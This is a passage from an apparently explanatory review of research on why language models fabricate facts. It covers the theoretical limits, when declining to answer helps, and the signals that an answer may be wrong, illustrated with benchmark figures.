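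By Xu and colleagues' definition, this system hallucinates whenever it declines a question for which f supplies an answer. The two groups would agree about what the system does but not about whether declining is an error. In a high-stakes setting, declining can cause harm, for example when a doctor needs an answer quickly, but it is a different kind of failure from stating the wrong dose.

The counterexample proves that a system can avoid fabrication, but it does not show how useful such a system can be. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) studies how large a set of yes-or-no questions an error-free system can be guaranteed to answer. A system may answer yes, answer no or abstain, and only a wrong yes or no counts as a hallucination.

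If the usual axioms for the arithmetic of whole numbers are consistent, they prove some statements, refute others and leave the rest undecided. No program can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, even if it is free to abstain on the rest.

Suppose a program searches for a proof and a refutation of a statement at the same time and answers as soon as it finds either. It never answers incorrectly, and it eventually answers every question that the axioms settle. But if there is neither a proof nor a refutation, it searches forever. To answer "I don't know", it has to stop searching, and any rule that always makes it stop will sometimes make it stop before it finds a proof or refutation that exists.

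In the formal argument, the statements to which the desired program would answer yes would form a set containing every provable statement and no refutable one, and a computer could decide what belongs to it. Logicians have long known that no such set exists. They call the provable and refutable statements "computably inseparable".

An error-free program must therefore abstain on some questions that have definite answers. The theorem does not establish how many such questions there are or whether anyone would ask them, and Imamura notes that it does not estimate real error rates. It also does not apply in areas where an algorithm can answer every question, such as whole-number arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. It does not apply to a finite set of questions either, such as what the maximum dose is for each drug on a hospital's list, because a program can store the answers.

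An algorithm may take too long to answer a question that it can settle in principle. Xu and colleagues include arithmetic that uses only addition in their list of hard problems, because the worst-case running time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. A system with a time limit would have to decline some of these questions, which reduces its coverage but does not make it fabricate.

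### Scatter or spike

A model can avoid Kalai and Vempala's bound by being miscalibrated, but Das and Srivastava show that miscalibration alone does not prevent fabrication. They use the same idealised setting, where the training data are true and every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If this rate is above zero, the model almost certainly fabricates some of the time.

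Let K be the maximum number of facts and U the number of unseen statements. With 99% probability,

fabrication rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − 100 × K ÷ U)

If there are a million facts and a trillion unseen statements, the factor in brackets is 0.9999. A model that puts 5% of its probability on unseen statements therefore fabricates almost 5% of the time, however poor its calibration.

A second bound guarantees a much lower minimum fabrication rate but holds with even higher probability. The choice between scattering and spiking matters for this bound. Suppose there are at most three facts and the model puts 20% of its probability on unseen statements. We divide 20% by four, one more than the maximum number of facts, to get a threshold of 5%.

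- If the model scatters its probability, so that no unseen statement gets more than 5%, the three facts can account for at most 15%. At least 5% must fall on falsehoods.
- If the model spikes, giving some unseen statement more than 5%, that statement is almost certainly false, because the model has no evidence with which to pick out a true one. Again, more than 5% falls on a falsehood.

In general, the fabrication rate is at least the innovation rate divided by (K + 1), with probability at least 1 − K/U. More training data cannot remove this lower bound as long as the innovation rate stays above zero.

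Within this framework, a model can avoid fabrication entirely only if it outputs nothing but statements it has seen. A refusal such as "I don't know" is safe if it is among those statements. A designer could meet this condition by having the model select from stored facts instead of composing new statements.

There are more ways to avoid or reduce fabrication outside the framework. A calculator can produce new statements that are true, because arithmetic follows rules. Das and Srivastava also note that feedback on a model's outputs may reduce fabrication while innovation continues. They suggest counting retrieved documents as part of what the system has seen, but the model can still add claims that are in neither the documents nor the training data.

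The literal definition of innovation also includes harmless rewordings of known facts. Das and Srivastava therefore tried a version that counts a sentence as new only if it differs enough in meaning from every training sentence. They trained simple models, which choose each word based on the few words before it, on 2,350 customer reviews. Under both definitions, the innovation rate closely tracked the share of outputs that human or AI judges said could not be reviews. This is limited evidence about fabrication, because the judges assessed whether a text read like a review and did not check its facts.

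### Staying valid by saying less

Another line of theory studies whether a system can keep producing new, valid statements if it sees only valid examples. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on a model that Kleinberg and Mullainathan introduced in 2024. In this model, a "language" is an infinite set of valid strings. An adversary secretly picks one language from a known collection and reveals its strings one by one. After each string, an algorithm must produce a string that the adversary has not yet revealed.

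Suppose the valid strings are either all multiples of 4 or all even numbers, and the adversary has revealed 4, 8 and 12. The algorithm can safely produce 16, which is valid in both cases, but 6 might be invalid. If the language is all even numbers, the cautious algorithm misses half of it until the adversary reveals a number such as 6.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can always succeed with only finitely many errors if the collection is countable, meaning its languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because earlier work had shown that identifying the language is often impossible. But their algorithm sometimes produces only a vanishing fraction of the valid strings.

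Summarising work by Kleinberg, Mullainathan, Kalavasis and others, Kalai and colleagues write that for many collections of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce invalid strings or fail to cover the full range of valid ones. According to Panigrahi and colleagues, Kleinberg and Wei later limited this loss of coverage with an algorithm that produces at least half of the language for any countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more, because an adversary may reveal the other half itself.

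For any error rate above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection of languages for which an algorithm can keep its long-run error rate at that level but no lower. For another collection, the adversary can stop any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string. These limits exist only for uncountable collections. Every program is a finite string, so the languages that programs can generate form a countable collection. An uncountable collection must therefore include languages that no program could generate, so these limits are unlikely to matter to a deployer.

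The positive results give deployers little reassurance either. A guarantee of "finitely many errors" sets no limit on their number, and the errors may continue for longer than a product's lifetime. The results also apply to an algorithm that selects its own outputs, whereas a chatbot has to respond to its users' questions. Deployers can still accept a narrower range of outputs, since a system for drug interactions does not need to produce every true sentence about medicine.

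### Fabrication from limited memory

Even a model that has seen every relevant fact can fabricate if it has too little memory to store them all. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) assumes perfect training data and a "closed world", in which any statement outside the known facts counts as false. The model only has to judge whether a statement is on the list of known facts, and it gives each statement a confidence between 0 and 1. Log-loss, a standard measure, penalises low confidence in facts and high confidence in falsehoods.

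One might expect a model with limited memory to forget some facts or to become less certain about them all. Guo and Li prove that the best strategy is different when facts are very rare among plausible statements. The model gives every fact the same high confidence and most falsehoods a confidence of zero. It gives the remaining falsehoods, a fraction q of the total, exactly the same confidence as the facts. The memory this requires is

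bits per fact = log₂(1 ÷ q)

With ten bits per fact, q is 1/1,024. One of Guo and Li's experiments used 10,000 13-digit identification numbers, drawn from ten trillion possible numbers. At ten bits per fact, about ten billion false numbers would look as genuine as the real ones. But a user who asked about a randomly chosen false number would be misled only about one time in a thousand, and each additional bit per fact would halve that rate.

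No confidence threshold can separate these falsehoods from the facts, because their scores are identical. A system that makes yes-or-no decisions can accept fewer falsehoods, but with the same memory it must then reject more facts.

Experimental results came close to the theory. Guo and Li trained small transformers to recognise 15,145 random strings, and some false strings received confidence scores in the same high range as the true ones. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, which has about two billion parameters, on random identification numbers and on real ISBNs (book identifiers). The fine-tuned models used 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. They stored at most about 0.27 bits per trainable parameter, compared with about 2 bits in the models trained from scratch. A model's size is therefore a poor guide to how much memory it uses for a particular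 set of facts.

This floor depends on the memory available, so designers can lower it. More training on the facts in question can increase the memory a model uses for them. Guo and Li add that memory is no longer the limiting factor when a system can look facts up in an external store.

### Does a model carry any sign of its own ignorance?

A general-purpose chatbot cannot work from a fixed list of questions, so to avoid fabrication by declining, it needs some signal that it lacks the answer. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that transformers have no such signal, and that "I do not know" has "no internal correlate" in them. On their account, a low probability indicates only that similar text was rare in training, and declining is just another phrase the model has learned to produce in certain contexts. They conclude that only an external check, not better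 incentives, can eliminate fabrication.

The evidence comes from a "Licensing Oracle", a program that compares a model's answers with a structured collection of facts and blocks any answer it cannot confirm. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, no false answer got through. This is a good argument for external checks where a reliable database exists. But a checker that already holds the correct facts should block false answers whether or not the model has an internal signal of its own ignorance, so the result does not show that the model lacks one.

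Other evidence indicates that models do produce signals of whether their answers are correct. Nakkiran and colleagues found that when base models gave short answers, agreement among repeated answers was a good guide to accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite Kadavath and others (2022), who found that a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, help predict whether its answers are correct. Karpowicz cites a 2026 study by Mason and Anand that also found internal signals to be predictive on average.

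A signal can be useful even if its origin is statistical. Rarity in the training text is what makes a model likely to be wrong about arbitrary facts. A deployer needs refusals to coincide with likely errors, which can happen even if the model has no concept of ignorance.

Even a useful internal signal can't guarantee that a fabrication will be caught. Karpowicz cites Dubanowska and colleagues (2025), who found that detectors trained on internal signals can rely on spurious correlations, which could make them fail on new kinds of questions. Karpowicz also cites a proof by Karbasi and colleagues (2025) that automated detection is impossible in general if the detector learns only from correct examples, but becomes possible if experts also supply labelled errors. And if Guo and Li's theory describes real models, some falsehoods receive the same confidence as facts. Ackermann and Emanuilov are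 probably wrong that models have no sign of ignorance, but they have good reason to want an external check when a single error could be serious.

### Which assumptions can a deployment break?

The table lists the main results, including the positive ones, whose guarantees disappear if their assumptions fail.

| Result | Main assumption | Can a deployed system break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala: a calibrated base model fabricates arbitrary facts | The model is calibrated | Yes, through post-training or by declining |
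| Xu and colleagues: every model errs on some input | The truth can be any computable function, declining can count as an error, and the model learns only from examples | Yes, by treating refusals as acceptable or consulting outside sources |
| Suzuki and colleagues: errors can become negligible | Good data cover nearly all likely questions | Yes, and rare facts often break it unintentionally |
| Karpowicz: four ideal properties conflict | Components compete over a fact they share, and the answer must be the best possible | Yes, by accepting a less satisfying answer |
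| Kalai and colleagues: a database with a calculator never fabricates | The database is correct and the system may decline | Yes, a wrong entry breaks it |
| Imamura: an error-free system must decline some answerable questions | The system must always respond, and no algorithm can settle every question in the subject | Yes, by restricting the subject, for example to a finite list |
| Das and Srivastava: any innovation almost certainly brings fabrication | Unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and nothing checks the output | Yes, by using stored facts, calculation or a verifier |
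| Kleinberg, Mullainathan, Kalavasis and others: validity conflicts with full breadth | The system must cover the full range of valid statements | Yes, by accepting a narrower range |
| Panigrahi and colleagues: some collections force a fixed error rate | The collection is uncountable | Yes, by limiting it to languages that programs can generate |
| Guo and Li: limited memory makes some falsehoods look like facts | The model must store random facts in limited memory | Yes, with an external store |
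| Ackermann and Emanuilov: a transformer cannot detect its own ignorance | Internal signals do not track missing knowledge | Probably, since such signals predict errors on average; an external checker does not need them |

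## Do real models fabricate at the rates the theory predicts?

Kalai and Vempala's bound predicts that base models will fabricate more as the singleton rate rises, and that miscalibration can allow them to fabricate less. Testing this requires full knowledge of the training data, so most of the evidence comes from small models that researchers trained themselves.

### Film records and invented biographies

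Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first such experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained bigram models on records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. A bigram model chooses each entry based only on the one before it, so it can fabricate a record by combining details from different films. After "science fiction", for example, it may write the year of any science fiction film in its training data, which usually makes the record false.

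Miao and Kearns varied the singleton rate by copying each record a random number of times and drawing 10,000 training examples from the enlarged pool. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the fabrication rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

Fabrication rose, as the theory predicts, but only half as much as the singleton rate alone would suggest. The difference comes from miscalibration, which also rose. If all 10,000 training examples are different, the Good–Turing estimate implies that the source would almost never produce one of them again. Yet about half of the models' output was true, and nearly all of that must have been copied from the training data. Under the bound, this is possible only if miscalibration was above roughly 40%. Miao and Kearns did not check the bound itself. The strength of each effect varied with the type and size of model, so they drew conclusions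 only about its direction.

They then made calibration worse on purpose, without changing the singleton rate, by giving extra weight to 312 of the 5,000 training records, or about 6%. This halved fabrication in some cases. Giving every record the same extra weight had no effect because the proportions stayed the same.

Miao and Kearns also fine-tuned two sizes each of the 2019 language models T5 and GPT-2 on invented biographies. In one run, 28% of the training examples were singletons, and 5% of the biographies appeared ten times each in the last third of the smaller T5 model's training. Fabrication in its freely generated text fell by about 40%.

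This result may not hold for current chatbots, most of which share GPT-2's basic design. In GPT-2, repetition late in training increased fabrication, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8% to 10%. Combining the two had no effect in any of the models.

Another problem is that the 40% figure measures fabrication in free text, which fell because the model wrote more often about people whose details it had learned well. That doesn't help a user who asks about somebody else. When Miao and Kearns prompted the T5 model for a particular person's details, its error rate stayed about the same as before the repetition, whereas ordinary training would have continued to lower it. Repetition also doesn't reduce the missing mass, since ten copies of one obituary contain nothing about anyone else. To estimate the floor, a developer would have to count singletons before making the copies.

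Kalai and Vempala reviewed Miao and Kearns' paper for the journal that published it, so it is useful that others have repeated part of the work. Das and Srivastava trained similar models on the same biographies. They counted a generated record as new if it was missing from the training data, and as false if it was missing from the full set of 10,000 biographies. The two rates were identical, so none of the new records were true. Das and Srivastava say they might have expected this, because nothing in the data indicates which combinations of name, birthplace and employer are real. Models that could look back three or more entries rarely produced new records, so they rarely fabricated.

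Das and Srivastava found a similar match in their experiment with customer reviews, but they say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

### Singletons in scientific data

The materials science experiments by Uzunoglu and colleagues come closer to modern practice. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, two models with downloadable weights, on entries from a public materials database. Each model had to give an exact formula from a set of chemical elements, some desired properties and a description of a crystal structure with the elements hidden. A singleton was a combination of elements that appeared only once in the fine-tuning data, and the researchers built training sets with singleton rates from 0% to 100%.

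They first tested gpt-oss-20b on materials held back from the same version of the database. As the singleton rate rose, the model produced more correct and more incorrect formulas that were absent from its training data. The theory predicts this when some unseen statements are more plausible than others.

The result was different for materials that entered the database later. At every singleton rate, 98% to 99% of the model's output was new, so that share could hardly increase. More singletons instead made more of the new formulas correct, so fabrication fell. With 16 attempts per material, the model found the right formula for 21.3% of materials at a singleton rate of zero and 27.8% at a rate of 100%. The theorem does not rule out this decrease, because it covers only output judged against the source of the training data, whereas users' questions often come from other sources.

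Miscalibration also affected the results here. When the researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on the same examples three or five times, its calibration error grew with the singleton rate, and more singletons no longer led to more discoveries.

Uzunoglu and colleagues did not calculate a floor for either model. They counted singletons only in the fine-tuning data, which is tiny compared with the text the models had already learned from. Their results support the link between singletons and new output, but not a particular fabrication rate.

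### Why outsiders cannot calculate the floor for a commercial model

The formula for the floor uses a singleton rate, which can't be calculated without counting how many facts appear once in the training data. Das and Srivastava point out that this data is rarely available for commercial models.

Counting singletons would be difficult even with the data. Kalai and colleagues assume that each fact can be written in only one way, which is reasonable for a date in a fixed format but not for ordinary prose. One article may say that a woman was born on 4 May 1950, and another that she turned 70 on 4 May 2020. A program that compares strings would count two singletons, although the same fact appears twice. Das and Srivastava used a measure of similarity in meaning, which can handle rewordings, and treated two sentences as equivalent if they scored at least 0.95. But two sentences that differ only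 in the date might also score above 0.95, and a program would then merge a true birthday with a false one.

The formula also subtracts miscalibration, which depends on the true frequencies in the source. Nobody knows these for the web. Miao and Kearns offer a substitute that compares the model's probabilities with frequencies in the training sample:

fabrication rate ≥ singleton rate − √(D ÷ 2) − smaller terms

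Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If D is 0.02, the formula subtracts 10 percentage points. One of the smaller terms covers sampling error. Statements are first grouped by the probability the model gives them, and with 200 groups and 100,000 examples, this term subtracts about another 2.7 points.

A developer could calculate this for its own base model if it solved the problem of wording, but an outsider could not, because calculating D also requires the training data. Even the developer's result would not be a lower bound for the post-trained model that customers use.

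### The puzzle of invented references

Models invent references even though published works should have a low singleton rate. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum fabrication rate, but it means that a low singleton rate does not guarantee a low fabrication rate.

Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself may be at fault, as with the trigram models that cannot choose between "her mind" and "his mind". Their general result puts a number on this. Let opt be the lowest error rate that any setting of a given network could achieve on the "is it valid?" test. Then

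err ≥ 2 × opt − |V|/|E| − δ

where the last two terms are the ratio of valid responses to errors and the miscalibration, as before. (With several prompts, the ratio uses the largest number of valid responses and the smallest number of errors for any prompt.) If even the best setting misjudged 5% of references, a calibrated model would get nearly 10% of them wrong. A network may also be capable of representing the references but fail to learn them well.

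This explanation and the singleton explanation lead to different predictions. A larger or better-trained network should invent fewer references even if its training data stay the same, but it still could not learn a birthday that was never in the data. Some weak evidence suggests that size matters for recall in general. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its closed-book benchmark, AA-Omniscience, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, and the company suggested that the model's three trillion parameters might be the reason. Guo and Li's theorem on limited memory also shows how a model can fabricate answers about facts that were in its training data.

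Miao and Kearns cite Agrawal and colleagues (2023), who found that follow-up questions about a fabricated reference can expose inconsistencies in the model's answers. This suggests that the model stores the invented work less firmly than a real one. Poor storage therefore seems a plausible cause of fabrication, but Kalai and colleagues present it only as a possibility. For a law firm, this means the model may get the citation wrong even for a famous case.

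### Closed-book results in late 2026

Nobody outside a laboratory can calculate the floor for a commercial model, so the available evidence is how often such models make mistakes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current AA-Omniscience benchmark (v1.1) has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Another language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partially correct or not attempted.

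In *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, Voss (2026) calls the 4.2% figure for this benchmark an "error floor". But the benchmark's own results page, from Artificial Analysis, lists a rate of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for a different model, Gemini 4 Argon. Voss probably attached Argon's figure to the wrong model.

The index leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so neither figure is a selective error rate. To convert either figure to one, we also need to know how many questions the model got right.

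Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score (right minus wrong) of 46, so it answered 22% of questions wrongly. Those wrong answers are 69% of the questions it did not get right (32% of the total) and 24% of the questions it answered (90% of the total). Carbon answered about 59% of questions correctly. This figure is the solution to a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54, where a is the share it got right, 0.11 is the fraction of the remaining questions it answered wrongly, and 0.54 is its net score.

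| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong | 4.5% | 22% |
| Neither | 37% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate on the index | 11% | 69% |
| Coverage | 63% | 90% |
| Selective error | 7% | 24% |

The figures for Carbon are rounded, and the last two rows treat every response that was neither right nor wrong as a refusal. Some were probably partial answers, and counting those as answers would raise coverage and slightly lower selective error.

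Argon's accuracy is not among the published headline figures, but its net score is outside the top three and so cannot be above 46. It therefore got at most about 48% of questions right. At 48% accuracy, a hallucination rate of 4% means that it answered about 2% of all questions wrong, and its selective error is about 4%. These two rates are close when a model gets about half the questions right. If Argon's accuracy were 30%, its selective error would be more than 8%.

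The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 30, then learns the answers to 25 of those it declined. Its hallucination rate on the index rises from 40% to 80% because fewer refusals remain in the denominator. Its selective error falls from 29% to 21%.

A model that knows little can also have a very low rate. In an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only about a billion parameters. If a model had a rate of 1% but answered only 2% of questions correctly, about a third of the answers it gave would be wrong.

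### Falling rates and the floor

The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. Gemini 3 Pro did best but had a hallucination rate of 88%. A year later, several models had rates below 15%, so the early rates were not the lowest that post-trained models could reach.

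Part of the improvement came from guessing less. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. Artificial Analysis put the newer model's accuracy at 55%, compared with 56% for the older one. Together, these results imply that the newer model declined far more of the questions it could not answer. By these figures, wrong answers fell from about 39% of questions to about 22%, and selective error fell from about 41% to 29%.

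Models also answer more questions correctly than they used to. As of spring 2026, the highest accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded was 57%, for GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 68% in the autumn on v1.1 of the benchmark, which leaves out questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but most models score lower on the new one, so the increase probably understates the progress.

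Removing easy questions also makes the remaining errors poor evidence of a floor. If the organisers keep replacing questions that models have mastered, error rates can stay well above zero while the models continue to improve. Better evidence would be that selective error, measured on a fixed set of questions at the same coverage, stopped falling from one generation of models to the next.

None of these results directly tests Kalai and Vempala's theorem. The models are post-trained and can decline to answer, their singleton rates are unknown, and the questions are not a random sample of their training text. Kalai and colleagues expect some questions, such as those about unlisted birthdays, to remain unanswerable for any model. A model that recognises such questions can decline them, so missing facts limit how many questions it can answer without forcing it to answer any wrongly.

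## How much does letting the model decline to answer help?

Whether a model should decline a question depends on how likely it is to be right and how bad a wrong answer would be. C. K. Chow worked out the general rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input, and researchers now apply it to language models.

### When an answer is worth giving

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and declining scores 0. If the chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

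p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

| Cost of an error (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −1.0 |

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes tests, some on medical questions, that deducted up to 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right.

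A test can also give partial credit for declining instead of penalizing errors. Kalai and colleagues show that 75% credit for declining creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. A model that estimates its chances accurately and answers only when they exceed 75% has an expected selective error below 25%.

Sometimes a refusal also loses points. If it loses A points, the threshold for answering drops to (L − A) ÷ (1 + L). With L at 9 and A at 1, the model should answer whenever it is more than 80% likely to be right. Finding p, the model's chance of being right, is harder than setting the threshold. As *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but does not ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of success.

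### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

An ordinary accuracy score sets L, the penalty for a wrong answer, to zero, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. Guessing that a stranger's birthday is 10 September has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

In OpenAI's 2025 summary, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last row follows from the other three.

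| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Selective error | 54% | 76% |

o4-mini ranks slightly ahead on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers as gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4. But gpt-5-thinking-mini was hardly reliable either, since more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

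For the Nature paper, Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, then repeated it with an instruction never to decline. The instruction raised GPT-5-mini's share of right answers from 16.0% to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%, but it also raised its share of wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7%. The extra answers covered about 62% of the test, and only about 9% of them were right, so GPT-5-mini had mostly been declining questions it would have gotten wrong.

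Developers who choose between models by accuracy will tend to reject models that decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for declining. The exception is WildBench, in which another language model grades responses to real chats on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4, while a fair answer containing fabrications could get a 5 or 6.

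### Asking twice

A developer can reduce guessing without retraining a model. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested one method on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered every question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. The system returned the first answer if they were and declined to answer if they weren't.

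In one part of the experiment, the prompt mentioned no scoring rule. The paper gives each model's accuracy and its net score (right minus wrong), so the share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score. For GPT-5 without the check, that is 49 − 5 = 44%. The table shows each rate before and after the check.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 99% → 70% | 28% → 13% |
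| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 93% → 56% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 96% → 51% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 67% → 54% | 45% → 37% |

The check removed 7 percentage points of GPT-5's right answers and 30 points of its wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the worst trade-off, losing 10 points of right answers and 19 points of wrong ones. The check is still worthwhile for Gemini 3 Pro if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. All four models score lower with the check if they are ranked by accuracy alone.

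In the other part, the prompt stated how much credit the model would get for declining, at levels equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models declined more often as the credit rose. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5's net score per 100 questions was 5 points with neither the stated rule nor the check, 18 with the rule alone, 28 with the check alone and 30 with both. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, stating the rule helped about as much as the check did.

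When the rule was stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, even at a penalty of zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining. Developers who adopted this kind of scoring would therefore have a reason to keep the check.

At penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the check, so declining every question would have scored higher. A negative score at a penalty of 9 means that fewer than 90% of the answers given were right, although the prompt had told the models to answer only when they were more than 90% confident. The check alone would not have been enough at this penalty. Under the hidden rule, Gemini 3 Pro with the check got 61% right and 9% wrong, which would score about −20 points per 100 questions at a penalty of 9.

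### Do models follow the rule they are given?

A model that declines more often after reading a scoring rule may be responding to the penalty, or only to the suggestion that it can decline. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated these effects in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

With a stated threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. Moon then added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", and the average rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with this line and by 5.5 points without it. One version treated up to 40% of questions inconsistently, for example by declining at one threshold and answering at a stricter one.

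Small changes in wording affected abstention more than the threshold did. With the threshold at 75%, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A line that allowed the models to decline but gave no threshold produced a rate of 55%.

Poor self-knowledge doesn't fully explain these failures. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. The models averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means that decisions follow the threshold exactly and 0 means that the threshold has no effect.

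Larger models seem to respond more to a stated confidence threshold, as the Nature study found, but not precisely. Moon cites Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. A hospital that writes "answer only if you are 95% sure" into a prompt therefore cannot assume that 95% of the answers will be right. Having a separate program apply the threshold would be safer.

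### Signals that an answer may be wrong

A separate program needs an estimate of the chance that an answer is right. The easiest way to get one is to ask the model for a percentage. Models tend to overstate their confidence, and those in Moon's study nearly always gave a number close to the maximum.

A related method shows the model its own answer, asks whether that answer is correct and uses the probability the model assigns to "yes". The raw probability can be badly misleading. When Moon applied a 75% threshold to one model's raw probabilities, the result was far worse than declining every question. After Moon adjusted the probabilities using questions with known answers, the result was slightly better than declining every question. An adjustment based on 100 questions was too crude to achieve this, but 200 were enough.

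Another signal is token probability, the probability the model gave to the words of its answer. Li and Du (2026) explain in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* that this measures uncertainty about wording rather than meaning. A model that is sure the answer is Paris may divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so that each looks doubtful. Two answers can also contradict each other even though they differ by only a single digit.

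Semantic entropy avoids this problem by comparing meanings. The program samples several answers to the same question and groups those that mean the same thing, usually with a smaller model that judges whether each answer implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If ten answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 1, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is about 3.3. The program declines to answer when the entropy is too high. The program needs many answers to every question, and Li and Du note that the result can depend on the order in which it groups the answers, mistakes in judging their meaning, and how many answers it samples.

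Internal probes are small classifiers that read a model's activations. They need only one answer from the model, but developers have to train them on answers already marked right or wrong. Li and Du warn that they may work poorly on new subjects.

Models also appear to use internal signals of this sort when deciding whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured models' confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. It then gave them the same questions with the option to decline, and estimated the confidence level at which each model was equally likely to answer or decline. According to Moon's review of related work, confidence predicts whether a model declines, and in one model it has a causal effect.

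### Why repeated errors get through

Agreement between samples is useful because a model that is guessing often guesses differently each time, but some errors repeat in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called an error "self-consistent" if all 15 meant the same as the original answer.

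They tested the main signals on two sets of questions, using four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The percentages below are the chance that a signal rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| The model's judgement of its own answer | 67–85% | 53–75% |
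| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Internal probe trained on the other question set | 86–92% | 69–79% |
| The same probe combined with one on a different model | 89–95% | 79–88% |

Semantic entropy was the best training-free signal for errors that varied between samples, and the worst for errors that repeated. A repeated error has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Some right answers vary a little between samples, so they have higher entropy and look more suspicious than the error. This is how the figure can fall below 50%.

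This problem may matter more with larger models. Among Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Agreement checks would then catch a smaller share of the remaining errors as models grow.

Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training data may cause some repeated errors, though they did not test this. The model would be copying these errors rather than fabricating them, but users would still receive them. Limited memory is another possible cause, since Guo and Li's theory predicts that a model with limited memory will be as confident in some falsehoods as in facts.

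A different model can help detect repeated errors because it usually makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error. Tan and colleagues therefore ran each answer through another model and trained a probe on that model's activations. Combining the two probes improved detection of repeated errors in every test, but they still missed some.

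### Questions about things that do not exist

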